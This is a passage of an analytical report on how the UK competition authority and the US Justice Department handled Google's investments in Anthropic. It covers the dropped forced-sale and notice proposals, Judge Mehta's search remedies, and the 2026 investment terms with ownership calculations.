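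By then it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence. The CMA had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because the industry was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The four-month limit has a real weakness as a way to police AI investments, because a stake may look unimportant when an investor acquires it and matter a great deal once the developer succeeds. However, the CMA found no material influence by Google over Anthropic as of November 2024, so if Google gained it later, that would be a new change of control.

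The CMA found a merger only in the case of Microsoft and Inflection. Microsoft had hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff and obtained a non-exclusive licence to its technology. According to Weil, the CMA treated this as the acquisition of part of a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor in chatbots or AI models for its loss to raise concerns.

### Why the finding did not clear the deal

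The Inflection decision is also the only one of the five in which the CMA reached a conclusion about harm to competition. In its Google decision, the CMA did not consider whether Google had become less willing to take customers from Claude, could exploit Anthropic's secrets or might deny compute to other developers, which were questions for a later stage of the analysis.

In the OpenAI case, the CMA wrote that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, also warned that the decision concerned only jurisdiction and was not a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA's Google decision did not include this warning, but the same logic applies. Headlines saying that the CMA "cleared" Google or gave Amazon "clearance", as in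 ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*, can mislead readers into thinking it found no competition concerns.

The CMA also limited its finding to the facts at the time. It said it had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form" and had relied on the information available on the date of the decision. A larger investment, or a contract that made Anthropic more dependent on Google, could therefore lead to a different finding.

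The decision also did not settle whether the partnership complied with other parts of UK competition law. Before the Google inquiry began, a coalition of civil society groups used Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) to urge the CMA to investigate the Microsoft and Amazon partnerships both as mergers and as possible anti-competitive agreements under the Competition Act 1998. The CMA can investigate an agreement under that Act whether or not one company controls the other.

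### Criticism from both sides

The civil society coalition thought that large technology companies had designed their deals to avoid merger review. Its main argument was that even when a contract lets a developer use any cloud, the developer has little reason to leave its current one if moving would be slow and expensive. The coalition also argued that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, citing Amazon's role as primary cloud provider, Anthropic's apparent duty to use Amazon's chips, early access to some Claude features for Amazon's customers, and the size of the investment.

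The CMA only partly answered this argument in its Google review. It agreed that a supplier could have influence without exclusivity, and it tested the point against internal documents. But it published no estimate of what it would cost Anthropic to leave Google's cloud or how long that would take. The argument is stronger against Amazon, which supplied more of Anthropic's compute, but the CMA never ruled on whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

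Simon Heath of the advisory firm Heligan Group questioned whether merger law suits AI partnerships, telling Tech Monitor that the CMA was "not really fit for purpose" for fast-moving new technologies. He said regulators usually look for a controlling share, while technology companies were putting billions into young businesses without taking a majority. The CMA does not need to find a majority stake, though, as the OpenAI case shows. Heath also thought that having two large investors would ease the CMA's concerns about Anthropic, which is close to the CMA's own reasoning.

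Tech Monitor complained that the decisions had no common rationale, which is partly true because the CMA gave different reasons for closing similar cases. But a deal has to meet every condition for jurisdiction, so the CMA can stop as soon as one fails. This saves time for the companies and the regulator but leaves questions such as Amazon's influence unanswered.

After the Google decision, Josh Mesout of the cloud company Civo told Computer Weekly that concerns about concentration in AI remained valid, and that dependence on a few large firms could still limit innovation and choice. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove criticised the OpenAI decision more harshly. In BBC News' *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, she linked it to the recent appointment of a former Amazon executive as the CMA's chair and accused the technology industry of persuading the prime minister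 to weaken the regulator. Her accusation cannot explain the Google decision, which the CMA issued more than three months before the OpenAI decision.

Business groups and lawyers had the opposite complaint. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, said the Google inquiry would create "fresh uncertainty" for a company that was still a challenger, according to ITPro's *Industry body hits out at CMA following launch of Google, Anthropic merger*. He warned that premature intervention would make it harder for new AI companies to collaborate and grow. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* argued that the CMA's test for dependence was so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer.

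Weil noted that companies had spent between two and fifteen months under investigation before learning that the CMA had no jurisdiction. It also thought some people would see the Anthropic and OpenAI decisions as a missed opportunity to explain when a partnership that helps competition between AI models might harm it in other markets. These complaints conflict, because explaining possible harm more fully would have required the CMA to do more work on deals it had no power to stop.

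Bamford defended the Google decision, saying it "provides greater clarity for businesses and their investors" and that merger reviews allowed the CMA to assess complex partnerships properly, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Anthropic welcomed the outcome and said its investors did not reduce its independence or its freedom to work with others. The decision gives companies a useful list of the features the CMA looks for, but the redactions make it hard to tell how much compute from one supplier would be too much.

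According to BBC News, Bamford wrote that the CMA was "not blind to the length of time" the OpenAI inquiry had taken and that the companies' relationship had kept changing. The law firm Macfarlanes suggested that the inquiry itself might have prompted some of those changes, which would mean an investigation can affect a partnership even when the regulator turns out to have no power over it. Google and Anthropic also revised their side letter in August 2024, during the CMA's review, but the CMA did not publish what they changed or why.

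## Why did the Justice Department ask that Google sell its AI stakes, then drop the request?

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies because it saw AI chatbots as the most likely future competition for Google's search engine. It dropped the request less than four months later, saying that new evidence pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences" for AI. It did not publish that evidence, and Donald Trump had returned to office less than seven weeks before the reversal, so people still disagree about the real reason.

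### The search case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, during the first Trump administration. A second group of states, led by Colorado, sued that December. On 5 August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolisation, by unlawfully maintaining monopolies in general search and in search text advertising (ads that look like ordinary links on a results page). Google paid Apple, phone makers and mobile carriers for exclusive default agreements, which gave it control of about half the search market, according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*.

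Default status matters because it brings a search engine more queries, which help it improve its results. Better results attract more users and then advertisers, whose spending funds further improvements. Mehta found that Google's agreements had denied rivals the queries they needed to catch up.

The court then had to choose a remedy. Each side submitted a proposed final judgment, the order it wanted the court to issue. The Justice Department and the states filed theirs on 20 November 2024. Under a schedule the court had set in September, they could file a revised version on 7 March 2025.

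### Why a search remedy could reach AI companies

People can ask a chatbot many of the questions they would type into a search engine. In their *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024), the Justice Department and the states argued that AI products that answer queries offered "the most likely long-term path" to a new generation of search competitors. They could also cite Mehta, who had called the addition of generative AI to search perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search quality.

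A chatbot can also lead people to a search engine, since many chatbots retrieve web links and current information from one. The proposed rules therefore classified such chatbots as "search access points", along with browsers and search apps. An AI developer could compete with Google's search engine, lead people to it, or do both.

The plaintiffs relied on Supreme Court rulings from 1959 and 1969 to argue that an antitrust remedy can extend to markets related to the one the defendant monopolised. They feared that if the court only banned payments for default status, Google could protect its search monopoly by gaining influence over the companies most likely to challenge it. They did not need to show that Google had acquired its AI stakes illegally, because they wanted the sale mainly to prevent future harm.

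That left the plaintiffs open to the objection that the sale had too little to do with the violation, since Google's investment in Anthropic played no part in the default agreements. In its 2001 ruling against Microsoft, the federal appeals court in Washington said that without a sufficient causal link between a firm's illegal conduct and its dominance, the remedy should be an order to stop the conduct. The plaintiffs answered that a court may restrict otherwise lawful conduct to keep an illegal practice from returning, and Supreme Court precedent supported them on that point. Mehta never had to decide whether this principle justified a forced sale, because the plaintiffs withdrew the request before the remedies hearing.

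Their economic argument was incomplete too. They wrote that Google's investments would reduce its rivals' incentives to challenge it, but a non-voting stake mainly changes the investor's incentives. Anthropic would hold back from competing with Google only if Google's advice swayed it or it feared losing Google's money and chips. The summary did not explain how a stake like Google's would reduce a rival's incentive to compete.

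### What the November 2024 proposal required

The proposed judgment would have barred Google from holding an interest in "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", as quoted by Mintz. The plaintiffs argued that such companies could enter Google's two monopoly markets and were "reasonably anticipated competitive threats" to search engines. The ban also covered rival search engines, search distributors and competing advertising technology.

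Google would have had to disclose the stakes it already owned, immediately stop using them to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months. The six-month limit comes from the summary's more detailed section, but the introduction calls for Google to sell "immediately". The summary is also inconsistent about new investments, which one passage prohibits outright and another would allow with the US government's prior approval.

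The summary did not name Anthropic or any other company whose shares Google would have to sell. The ban covered Anthropic because the company controlled an AI product, Claude. The ban applied to any investment or interest, so it would probably have covered Google's convertible notes as well as its non-voting shares.

The plaintiffs presented the proposal as provisional. They were still gathering evidence from Google and other companies, and reserved the right to add, remove or change provisions before March.

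### The objections from Google and Anthropic

Google said the proposal would hurt consumers and America's technological leadership, and would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence". According to Mintz, it also argued that national security required it to keep its AI investments. Google had an interest in making these arguments, but a ban on investing in AI companies would have stopped some investment. It was less clear whether other investors would replace that money.

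On 14 February 2025, Anthropic asked Mehta for permission to take part in the remedies hearing as a friend of the court, an outsider that offers information or argument without becoming a party. It wanted to file a brief and written testimony from Tom Brown, one of its co-founders. According to MediaPost, Anthropic wrote that forcing Google to sell its stake quickly could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money, which would damage its ability to develop products and "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier".

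The sale could have lowered the price at which Anthropic sold new shares, though it would not have taken money out of the company, because the buyers would have paid Google for existing shares. At the January 2025 valuation of about $60 billion, Google's 14% was worth roughly $8.4 billion, and buyers could have pushed for a discount because they would have known that Google had six months to sell. If Google had accepted a 25% discount and new investors had then valued Anthropic at $45 billion, Anthropic would have had to give up about 4.4% of the company to raise another $2 billion, instead of 3.3%. Investors who had bought Google's shares might also have had less money left for new ones.

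These numbers are only an illustration, and the discount in particular is uncertain. Investors were competing to put money into leading AI developers, so Google might have found buyers at close to the full price. But the proposal restricted collaborations as well as investments, so Anthropic could also have lost access to Google's chips, which could have hurt it much more than a change of shareholder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google* reports that Anthropic told the court that a remedy forcing Google to "terminate its relationship with Anthropic" would harm competition generally.

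Anthropic also argued that the proposal would give an "unjustified windfall" to its much larger competitors, naming OpenAI, Meta and Google. It said that by weakening Claude, the plaintiffs would cause the harm to competition that they wanted to cure. This argument is serious if the sale would have left Anthropic short of money, but weaker if Anthropic could easily have found other investors. In that case Google, with no stake in Anthropic to protect, would have had more reason to compete for Claude's customers.

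Anthropic complained that the proposal had surprised it, since Google's AI investments "were never part of this case". The plaintiffs replied that they had raised the possibility of a forced separation in October 2024, four months before Anthropic came to court.

In their response of 28 February, the plaintiffs did not object to a brief from Anthropic but opposed Brown's testimony. They said they would need to question Brown and get more documents from Anthropic, and that too little time remained before the April hearing, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention in Google search monopoly* (2025) reported that they also argued Google adequately represented Anthropic's interests. This argument was awkward for the plaintiffs, who wanted to separate the two companies because Google had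 reasons to hold AI rivals back. Anthropic had also just listed Google among the companies that would profit from Anthropic's losses.

### The revised proposal of March 2025

A week later the plaintiffs dropped their request that Google sell its AI stakes. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing indicated a risk that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The plaintiffs were still concerned that Google could use its "sizable capital" to influence AI companies, so they proposed requiring Google to notify them before making new investments.

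| | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's existing AI stakes | Sell within six months | Keep |
| New investments in AI companies | Banned, or allowed only with US approval | Allowed after notice and a waiting period |
| Chrome browser | Sell | Sell |
| Android operating system | Google may sell it at once or accept restrictions; court can order a sale if those fail | Google must accept restrictions; court can order a sale if those fail |

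The notice clause was broad. It applied to "any interest" in a company that competed with Google in search or search advertising, or that controlled a search access point or a generative AI product. This covered financial and managerial interests, including shares and loans. The clause set no minimum investment or percentage, so even a tiny purchase would have counted. A convertible loan to Anthropic, such as the $750 million one Google planned for September 2025, would plainly have qualified.

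The clause was broader still because the definition of a generative AI product included any software, service or feature that "involves or makes use of" generative AI. Read literally, the definition could have covered an online shop with an AI assistant, even if the shop had no connection with search. The proposal also required Google to report a deal if it was unsure whether it had to.

Google would have followed these steps:

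1. **Notice:** at least 30 calendar days before acquiring an interest, Google sends a notification to the US government and the states, including the names of the main negotiators and all management or strategic plans that discuss the deal.
2. **Questions:** within those 30 days, the US government can ask in writing for more information.
3. **Second wait:** if it does, Google cannot complete the deal until 30 calendar days after it has supplied everything requested.

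If Google gave notice on 1 March and the government asked no questions, Google could complete the deal on 31 March. If the government asked for documents and Google finished supplying them on 1 May, Google would have to wait until 31 May. Google could ask for an early end to either waiting period.

This procedure copied much of the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires companies to report large acquisitions before they close. Deals Google already had to report under the Act were exempt from the separate notification, so the clause would have mattered most for deals the Act did not cover.

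Google would also have had to give notice before expanding a partnership or collaboration with an AI company. A larger cloud contract with Anthropic could have fallen under this rule, even if Google bought no more shares. But the proposal measured the 30-day waiting period from the purchase of assets or an interest, and did not specify how it would apply to a contract.

The biggest change in the March proposal was that the government would have to act to stop an investment. The stricter November wording barred Google from investing at all, and the looser wording required it to get permission. Under the March proposal, the government could delay a deal by asking for information, but to stop it, the government would have to challenge it under ordinary antitrust law, which the plaintiffs kept the right to do.

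### Anthropic's fight over the notice clause

Anthropic filed its reply to the plaintiffs on 7 March, the same day they dropped the proposed sale, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* (2025). Mehta told Anthropic's lawyers to attend a hearing three days later. Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot* reported that the plaintiffs then argued that Anthropic's request was moot.

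But Anthropic also objected to the notice clause, and *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported that the company was still asking to be heard because of it. Mehta denied the request on 3 April, though Apple, which had asked for a much larger role, had received permission to submit affidavits and a written argument.

Anthropic nevertheless filed a brief by 9 May, the last scheduled day of the remedies hearing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says DOJ Proposal to Monitor Google's AI Investments Would Harm Competition*. Two tech industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet, joined the brief. Anthropic argued that without Google's investments and partnerships, the largest technology companies, including Google, would dominate the most advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*.

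This argument is less convincing against a notice requirement than against a forced sale, because Google could still have invested, usually after a month's wait. But a developer that needed money quickly might have preferred an investor that could pay at once, and a long request for documents could have delayed a deal by months. The breadth of the clause made such delays more likely.

In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), filed on 29 May, the plaintiffs responded to this kind of concern by arguing that the clause would not burden AI developers, because investors other than Google were funding them well. They cited Google's economic expert, Lorin Hitt, who had testified that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI" and that data, skilled staff and computing power were available to competing developers. Mehta issued the remedies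 decision on 2 September 2025, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

### Did new evidence change the government's mind?

The plaintiffs' own explanation fits the timetable, and their late change to the AI provision was not suspicious in itself. The court had scheduled the March revision before the presidential election, and the plaintiffs had said in November that their proposal might change as they gathered evidence. They also changed other provisions in the same filing, including the rules on Android and advertising.

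The plaintiffs' explanation is weak because it lacks detail. Their summary cites specific pages of Mehta's 2024 ruling on other subjects, but no document, witness or figure to support the supposed risk to AI. It also does not specify the unintended consequences, which could have included less money for small developers, a fall in Anthropic's value or the loss of a cloud partnership.

The evidence that the plaintiffs later took from Hitt also weakens the claim that a forced sale would hurt AI developers. If AI developers could raise plenty of money without Google, they had less to fear from losing it as a shareholder. A company can attract new investors and still suffer if its second-largest backer has to sell everything in six months, so the contradiction is not complete. Hitt also testified after the March filing, so that testimony cannot have been the reason for it. Still, the testimony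 makes the unpublished evidence harder to take on trust.

### Did Anthropic persuade the government?

Anthropic had warned of harm to AI competition three weeks before the plaintiffs raised a similar concern. The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic had some influence on the plaintiffs, who had certainly read its arguments, since they responded to them in court.

There is no direct evidence that those arguments were decisive. On 28 February the plaintiffs said they had still not had a chance to question Brown or obtain the documents they needed to test Brown's account. They attributed the March change to evidence from the remedies process, in which they were also questioning Google and other companies. If Anthropic had fully persuaded them, they would probably not have replaced the proposed sale with a notice clause that Anthropic also opposed.

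This explanation is difficult to rule out because part of the record is sealed. Anthropic redacted the public versions of its brief and Brown's declaration, and Mehta closed part of the 10 March hearing to the public. He later allowed the court reporter to give the sealed part of the transcript to the Justice Department and Anthropic.

### Did the change of administration matter?

Mintz called the reversal "the first concrete sign" that the Biden and Trump administrations differed on how closely the Justice Department should scrutinise AI. It saw the decision as consistent with the Trump administration's generally hands-off approach to AI. The reversal did follow the change in leadership, and the new officials had the power to make it.

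But the new administration was not generally lenient with Google. It still asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, which would be much more disruptive than selling a minority stake in Anthropic. It also continued to seek data that Google used to train its AI models, and asked for more information about that data at the 10 March hearing. Google had cited national security as a reason to keep its AI investments, but the plaintiffs did not mention it when they explained why they had dropped their request for a sale. By May they were arguing that selling Chrome raised no national security concerns.

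The states' participation also counts against a purely political explanation. The Democratic attorneys general of California, Colorado and New York joined the revised proposal, though they did not answer to the Trump administration and could have asked the court to keep the forced sale. They may have decided that keeping the case united mattered more than one provision the federal government no longer wanted to defend. Some Justice Department lawyers, including Karl Herrmann and David Dahlquist, also worked on both proposals, though their superiors could have made the final decision.

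The change of administration and the new evidence may both have influenced the decision. Officials who wanted AI companies to grow with less interference would have needed less proof that a forced sale was risky. That would explain why they stopped asking Google to sell its AI stakes but still asked it to sell Chrome. No public evidence shows whether the previous leadership would have decided differently given the same information.

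## What does the final search judgment say about Google's AI investments?

The final judgment does not limit Google's investments in AI companies or require Google to report them. Judge Mehta rejected the proposed advance-notice clause on 2 September 2025, in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On 5 December he signed the *Final Judgment* (2025), which contains no version of the clause. He no longer had to decide whether to make Google sell its AI stakes.

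The judgment does restrict how Google distributes its Gemini chatbot. It also gives some competitors access to Google's search data, which Anthropic could try to obtain.

### Why Mehta rejected the notice clause

The plaintiffs told Mehta that the clause would stop Google from getting around the rest of the judgment. They argued that early notice of a deal would let them step in before it undercut the effort to restore competition. They called the clause "minimally burdensome" and said it would also help them follow a fast-changing market. Their lawyer confirmed that they wanted to hear about deals below the HSR Act's minimum reporting threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025.

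Mehta wrote that the clause was "not tailored to fit Google's unlawful conduct" because his 2024 ruling "involved no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture by Google". Under *Zenith Radio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, a judge cannot use one violation as a reason to police unrelated ones in the future.

Mehta also cited a 2002 decision in the states' case against Microsoft. The states wanted Microsoft to give 60 days' notice of investments in fields ranging from cable networks to insurance, and the judge in that case refused because the proposal was so far removed from the violation. Mehta acknowledged that the Microsoft proposal was much broader than the one before him. But the difference was smaller than it looks, because the notice clause in the Google case defined AI products so broadly. When the plaintiffs reused that definition in a later draft, Mehta found that it covered "a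 near infinite swath of industries and products".

Anthropic had warned the judge in May 2025 that the clause would harm competition in AI, but he did not rely on that argument when he rejected the clause. He also did not find that Google's stake in Anthropic was harmless. His ruling is therefore good evidence of how far a search remedy can reach, but not of whether the stake weakens competition.

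Mehta left the parties to draft a judgment based on his decisions. They could not agree and filed competing drafts on 17 September 2025. In a brief filed that day, Google (2025) objected to the plaintiffs' draft terms on AI products, distribution contracts, data sharing, the technical committee and enforcement. None of its main objections concerned investments, which suggests that the plaintiffs had accepted defeat on the notice clause. Mehta held a hearing on the drafts on 8 October and explained his choices in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment.

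### How AI competition affected the remedy

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing in 2025 it had become a central issue. The September opinion named OpenAI 30 times and Anthropic six times, according to a CNBC count quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

Mehta found the AI market "highly competitive", with many new companies and plenty of capital. The abridged edition of his opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), includes OpenAI's estimate of US market shares in December 2024: about 85% for OpenAI, 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. With those shares in O'Brien and Salop's formula, Google's 14% stake in Anthropic adds about 3 points to the concentration index, far below the 84 points in the earlier illustration. But the estimate is old, and Claude's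 share among software developers could be much higher.

The finding about capital also calls for caution because much of Anthropic's funding had come from Google and Amazon. Money from a competitor is weaker evidence of independent competition than money from an ordinary investor.

Mehta relied on AI competition most clearly when he rejected a ban on payments for default placement. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Mehta feared that a ban would hurt phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers. He also thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Their funding gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors" if better products appeared. He also saw it as a reason for caution before putting Google at a disadvantage in AI.

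He refused to break up Google mainly for reasons other than AI. He found that Google's illegal agreements had helped it keep its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine and other lawful advantages. In his view, the evidence did not tie Google's dominance closely enough to the illegal conduct to justify a forced sale of Chrome. Chrome also relies heavily on Google's engineers and computer systems, so a sale could have made it worse for users.

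The speed of change in AI also influenced how long the judgment would last. The plaintiffs wanted ten years and Google wanted three. Mehta chose six, including a year to set up the new arrangements, because he thought a ten-year order could become outdated.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reported that many critics rejected Judge Mehta's reasoning on payments, partly because Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid competitors for default placement. Mehta accepted that continued payments could weaken his other remedies, and said he was prepared to reconsider banning them if competition did not recover. The criticism is strongest in the case of smaller chatbots such as Claude, whose developers cannot easily match Google's payments however good their products are.

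### What he ordered and refused

These are the decisions that matter most to Anthropic:

| Proposed measure | Decision | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before AI investments | Refused | Google can invest more without notice under this judgment |
| Ban on exclusive distribution of Search, Chrome and Gemini | Ordered | Phone makers can offer Claude alongside Gemini |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Refused | Google can still pay for Gemini's placement |
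| Sale of Chrome, and possibly Android later | Refused | Google keeps two important ways to reach users |
| Ban on favouring its own products | Refused | Google can build Gemini into Chrome |
| Ban on retaliation against competitors | Refused | Anthropic gets no special protection from Google |
| Access to search data and results | Ordered in a narrower form | Anthropic can apply |
| Access to data used to train Gemini | Refused | Anthropic cannot get this data through the judgment |

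The proposed retaliation rule could have mattered a good deal to Anthropic, which depends on Google for chips and money. It would have barred Google from retaliating "in any form" against anyone for competing with its search engine. Read literally, that would have stopped Google from withholding chips from Anthropic because Claude was taking searches from Google. Mehta rejected the rule because it did not define retaliation and because the plaintiffs had shown that some partners feared retaliation, but not that Google had retaliated.

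### Limits on distributing Gemini

Google cannot require a phone maker to carry Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play app store or any other Google app. It also cannot pay a phone maker or mobile carrier to keep Claude or another company's chatbot off a device. Its distribution agreements for Gemini can last no more than a year, and when it pays Apple or another browser developer for default placement, the contract must let them promote competing AI products.

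Google had asked for looser rules on Gemini than on its search engine. It wanted to be able to require partners licensing Google Maps or YouTube to carry Gemini exclusively, and argued that it had no market power in chatbots. Mehta called this "self-defeating", since it would let Google repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

The judge treated exclusive deals for Gemini differently from AI investments because he was looking at the type of conduct, not the type of product. Neither Gemini nor Google's AI stakes played any part in the original violation, but an exclusive deal for Gemini would closely resemble the illegal search deals, while a purchase of Anthropic's shares would not. The plaintiffs feared that exclusive deals and investments could both protect Google from the same competitors, but they had not proved at trial that Google used investments in this way.

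Claude counts as a competing AI product under the judgment. Mehta limited the definition to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, and Google accepted in its September brief that this wording covered Claude. The judgment defines a third-party AI product as one that Google does not own, and a minority stake in Anthropic does not make Google the owner of Claude.

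These rules give Anthropic a chance to have Claude installed on phones next to Google Search, but phone makers can decline or let Google pay them to make Gemini the default. The rules apply to devices and browsers, so they do not affect Google's sale of Claude through Vertex AI.

### Could Anthropic get Google's search data?

Anthropic could apply, but it would have to become what the judgment calls a "Qualified Competitor". Any company that provides an AI product of the kind covered by the judgment in the US already counts as a competitor. To qualify, it must also:

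- meet data security standards and accept regular audits;
- show a plan to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search advertising;
- pose no risk to US national security; and
- apply again every year.

The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, after consulting the technical committee. Mehta expected companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with the annual renewal, but he did not consider Anthropic's position. Anthropic might find it hardest to show that it plans to compete with search engines, since much of its business comes from software developers. The phrase "in or with" helps Anthropic, because a chatbot can compete with search engines without becoming one. Nothing in the criteria excludes a company because Google owns part of it.

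A company that qualifies can get three main kinds of help:

1. **Search index data:** Google provides a one-time list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. The company still has to collect the pages itself.
2. **User data:** at least twice, Google provides data on what people searched for and how they responded to the results, after applying privacy protections.
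3. **Search results and adverts:** Google supplies these under five-year licences. In the first year, a company can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US queries, and the limit then falls so that the company has to develop its own search technology.

This could improve the web searches that chatbots such as Claude run before answering. Witnesses told Mehta that a new company could fairly quickly build an index good enough for about 80% of queries, but that the other 20%, on rare or obscure subjects, were much harder. Companies that license the index and user data may use them to serve chatbot users as well as search engine users.

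However, Google only has to supply results for queries from people in the US, and "synthetic queries" do not qualify. The judgment does not define that term, so it is unclear whether searches that an AI agent writes while working on a user's task would be excluded. If they were, the results would be much less useful to Anthropic.

Anthropic would depend on Google for something besides chips, money and distribution. This dependence would be less worrying than the others because the court sets the main terms and Google must treat a qualified company no worse than its existing search partners.

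### Did the judgment affect the April 2026 investment?

The final search judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, 60 days after Mehta signed it. It did not require Google to notify anyone of its investment in Anthropic, wait before making it, or keep it below a certain size. A rejected clause would have required Google to give notice and wait, unless the HSR Act already required it to report the investment.

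The judgment still lets the plaintiffs inspect Google's documents, interview its staff and demand written answers under oath, but only about "any matters contained in this Final Judgment". An ordinary purchase of Anthropic shares is not one of those matters. If the purchase contract also required Anthropic to distribute Gemini or Google Search, the plaintiffs would have good grounds to request the contract, because the judgment restricts such terms.

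The technical committee has broader formal powers. Its five experts can inspect any document held by Google's staff and examine the company's source code, but their job is to monitor compliance with the judgment. They must alert the plaintiffs if they believe Google is trying to get around the judgment's terms or "intended purposes". They could raise concerns about an investment that seemed designed to stop a company from competing in search, but they could not block it. The plaintiffs could not use the committee's reports as evidence in a separate case against the investment.

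### Could the appeals bring back a limit on investments?

Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked it to give the case priority and hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins outright, the judgment will have no legal basis, and Anthropic will lose its chance to obtain search data under it.

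In its July 2026 appeal, the government asked the court to uphold the finding of a violation but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported that the states also want a ban on payments for default placement, arguing that without one, Google can use the proceeds of its past violations to buy future defaults. A ban could help Claude win a place on phones, but it would not affect Google's shares in Anthropic.

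No party is reported to have challenged Mehta's decision on the notice clause. The clause could return if the appeals court told him to reconsider the remedies as a whole and the plaintiffs proposed it again. The plaintiffs can also ask him to change the judgment at any time while it is in force. Either way, they would have to explain how a limit on investments relates to illegal default agreements, and they failed to persuade him of that in 2025. A forced sale would be even harder to obtain, because it would need a stronger link to the violation than a notice requirement would.

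The parties are still arguing over how to carry out the existing judgment. Google has told Mehta's court that the plaintiffs are demanding measures beyond what he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

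## What did Google commit in April 2026, and what had it become by the stock listing?

In April 2026, Google promised to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic, with $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. By 20 November 2026, when Anthropic's stock listing closed, Google had paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion. It owned a little over 13% of the company, slightly less than the 14% in the 2025 court filings, because Anthropic's share price had risen steeply and the company had sold many shares to other investors.

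### The April announcement

Anthropic announced the deal on 24 April 2026. Google would invest the first $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion and help Anthropic expand its computing capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* reported that the new capacity was five gigawatts. Companies often measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, and a large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Amazon had announced a similar deal a few days earlier, with $5 billion immediately, up to $20 billion later and up to five gigawatts of capacity.

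Google's April terms valued Anthropic at $350 billion, while other accounts put its value at $380 billion. Both figures reflect the share price in the $30 billion Series G funding round that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led in February 2026. Anthropic was valued at $350 billion before that money arrived and $380 billion afterwards, so Google apparently paid the same price per share as the February investors.

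Google and Anthropic signed the contract in March, before the announcement, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on Anthropic's stock-market filing. The first $10 billion bought non-voting preferred shares. The "performance targets" were targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, combined with conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies.

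Anthropic redacted the revenue targets from the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). It did disclose that it had exceeded them in the past, which suggests they were not very demanding.

### How much of Anthropic could $40 billion buy?

At a valuation of $350 billion, $10 billion is 2.9% of Anthropic and $40 billion is 11.4%. If Google had added 11.4% to its reported 14%, it would have owned more than 25%, above the 15% ceiling in the court filings.

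That sum is too high, because the new shares that Google buys also dilute the ones it already owns. A better calculation starts with the $380 billion that Anthropic was worth after the February round:

Google's new share = (old share × $380 billion + investment) ÷ ($380 billion + investment)

| | $10 billion | $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fraction of $350 billion | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Share of Anthropic bought, after counting the new shares | 2.6% | 9.5% |
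| Google's total, if it started with 14% | 16.2% | 22.2% |

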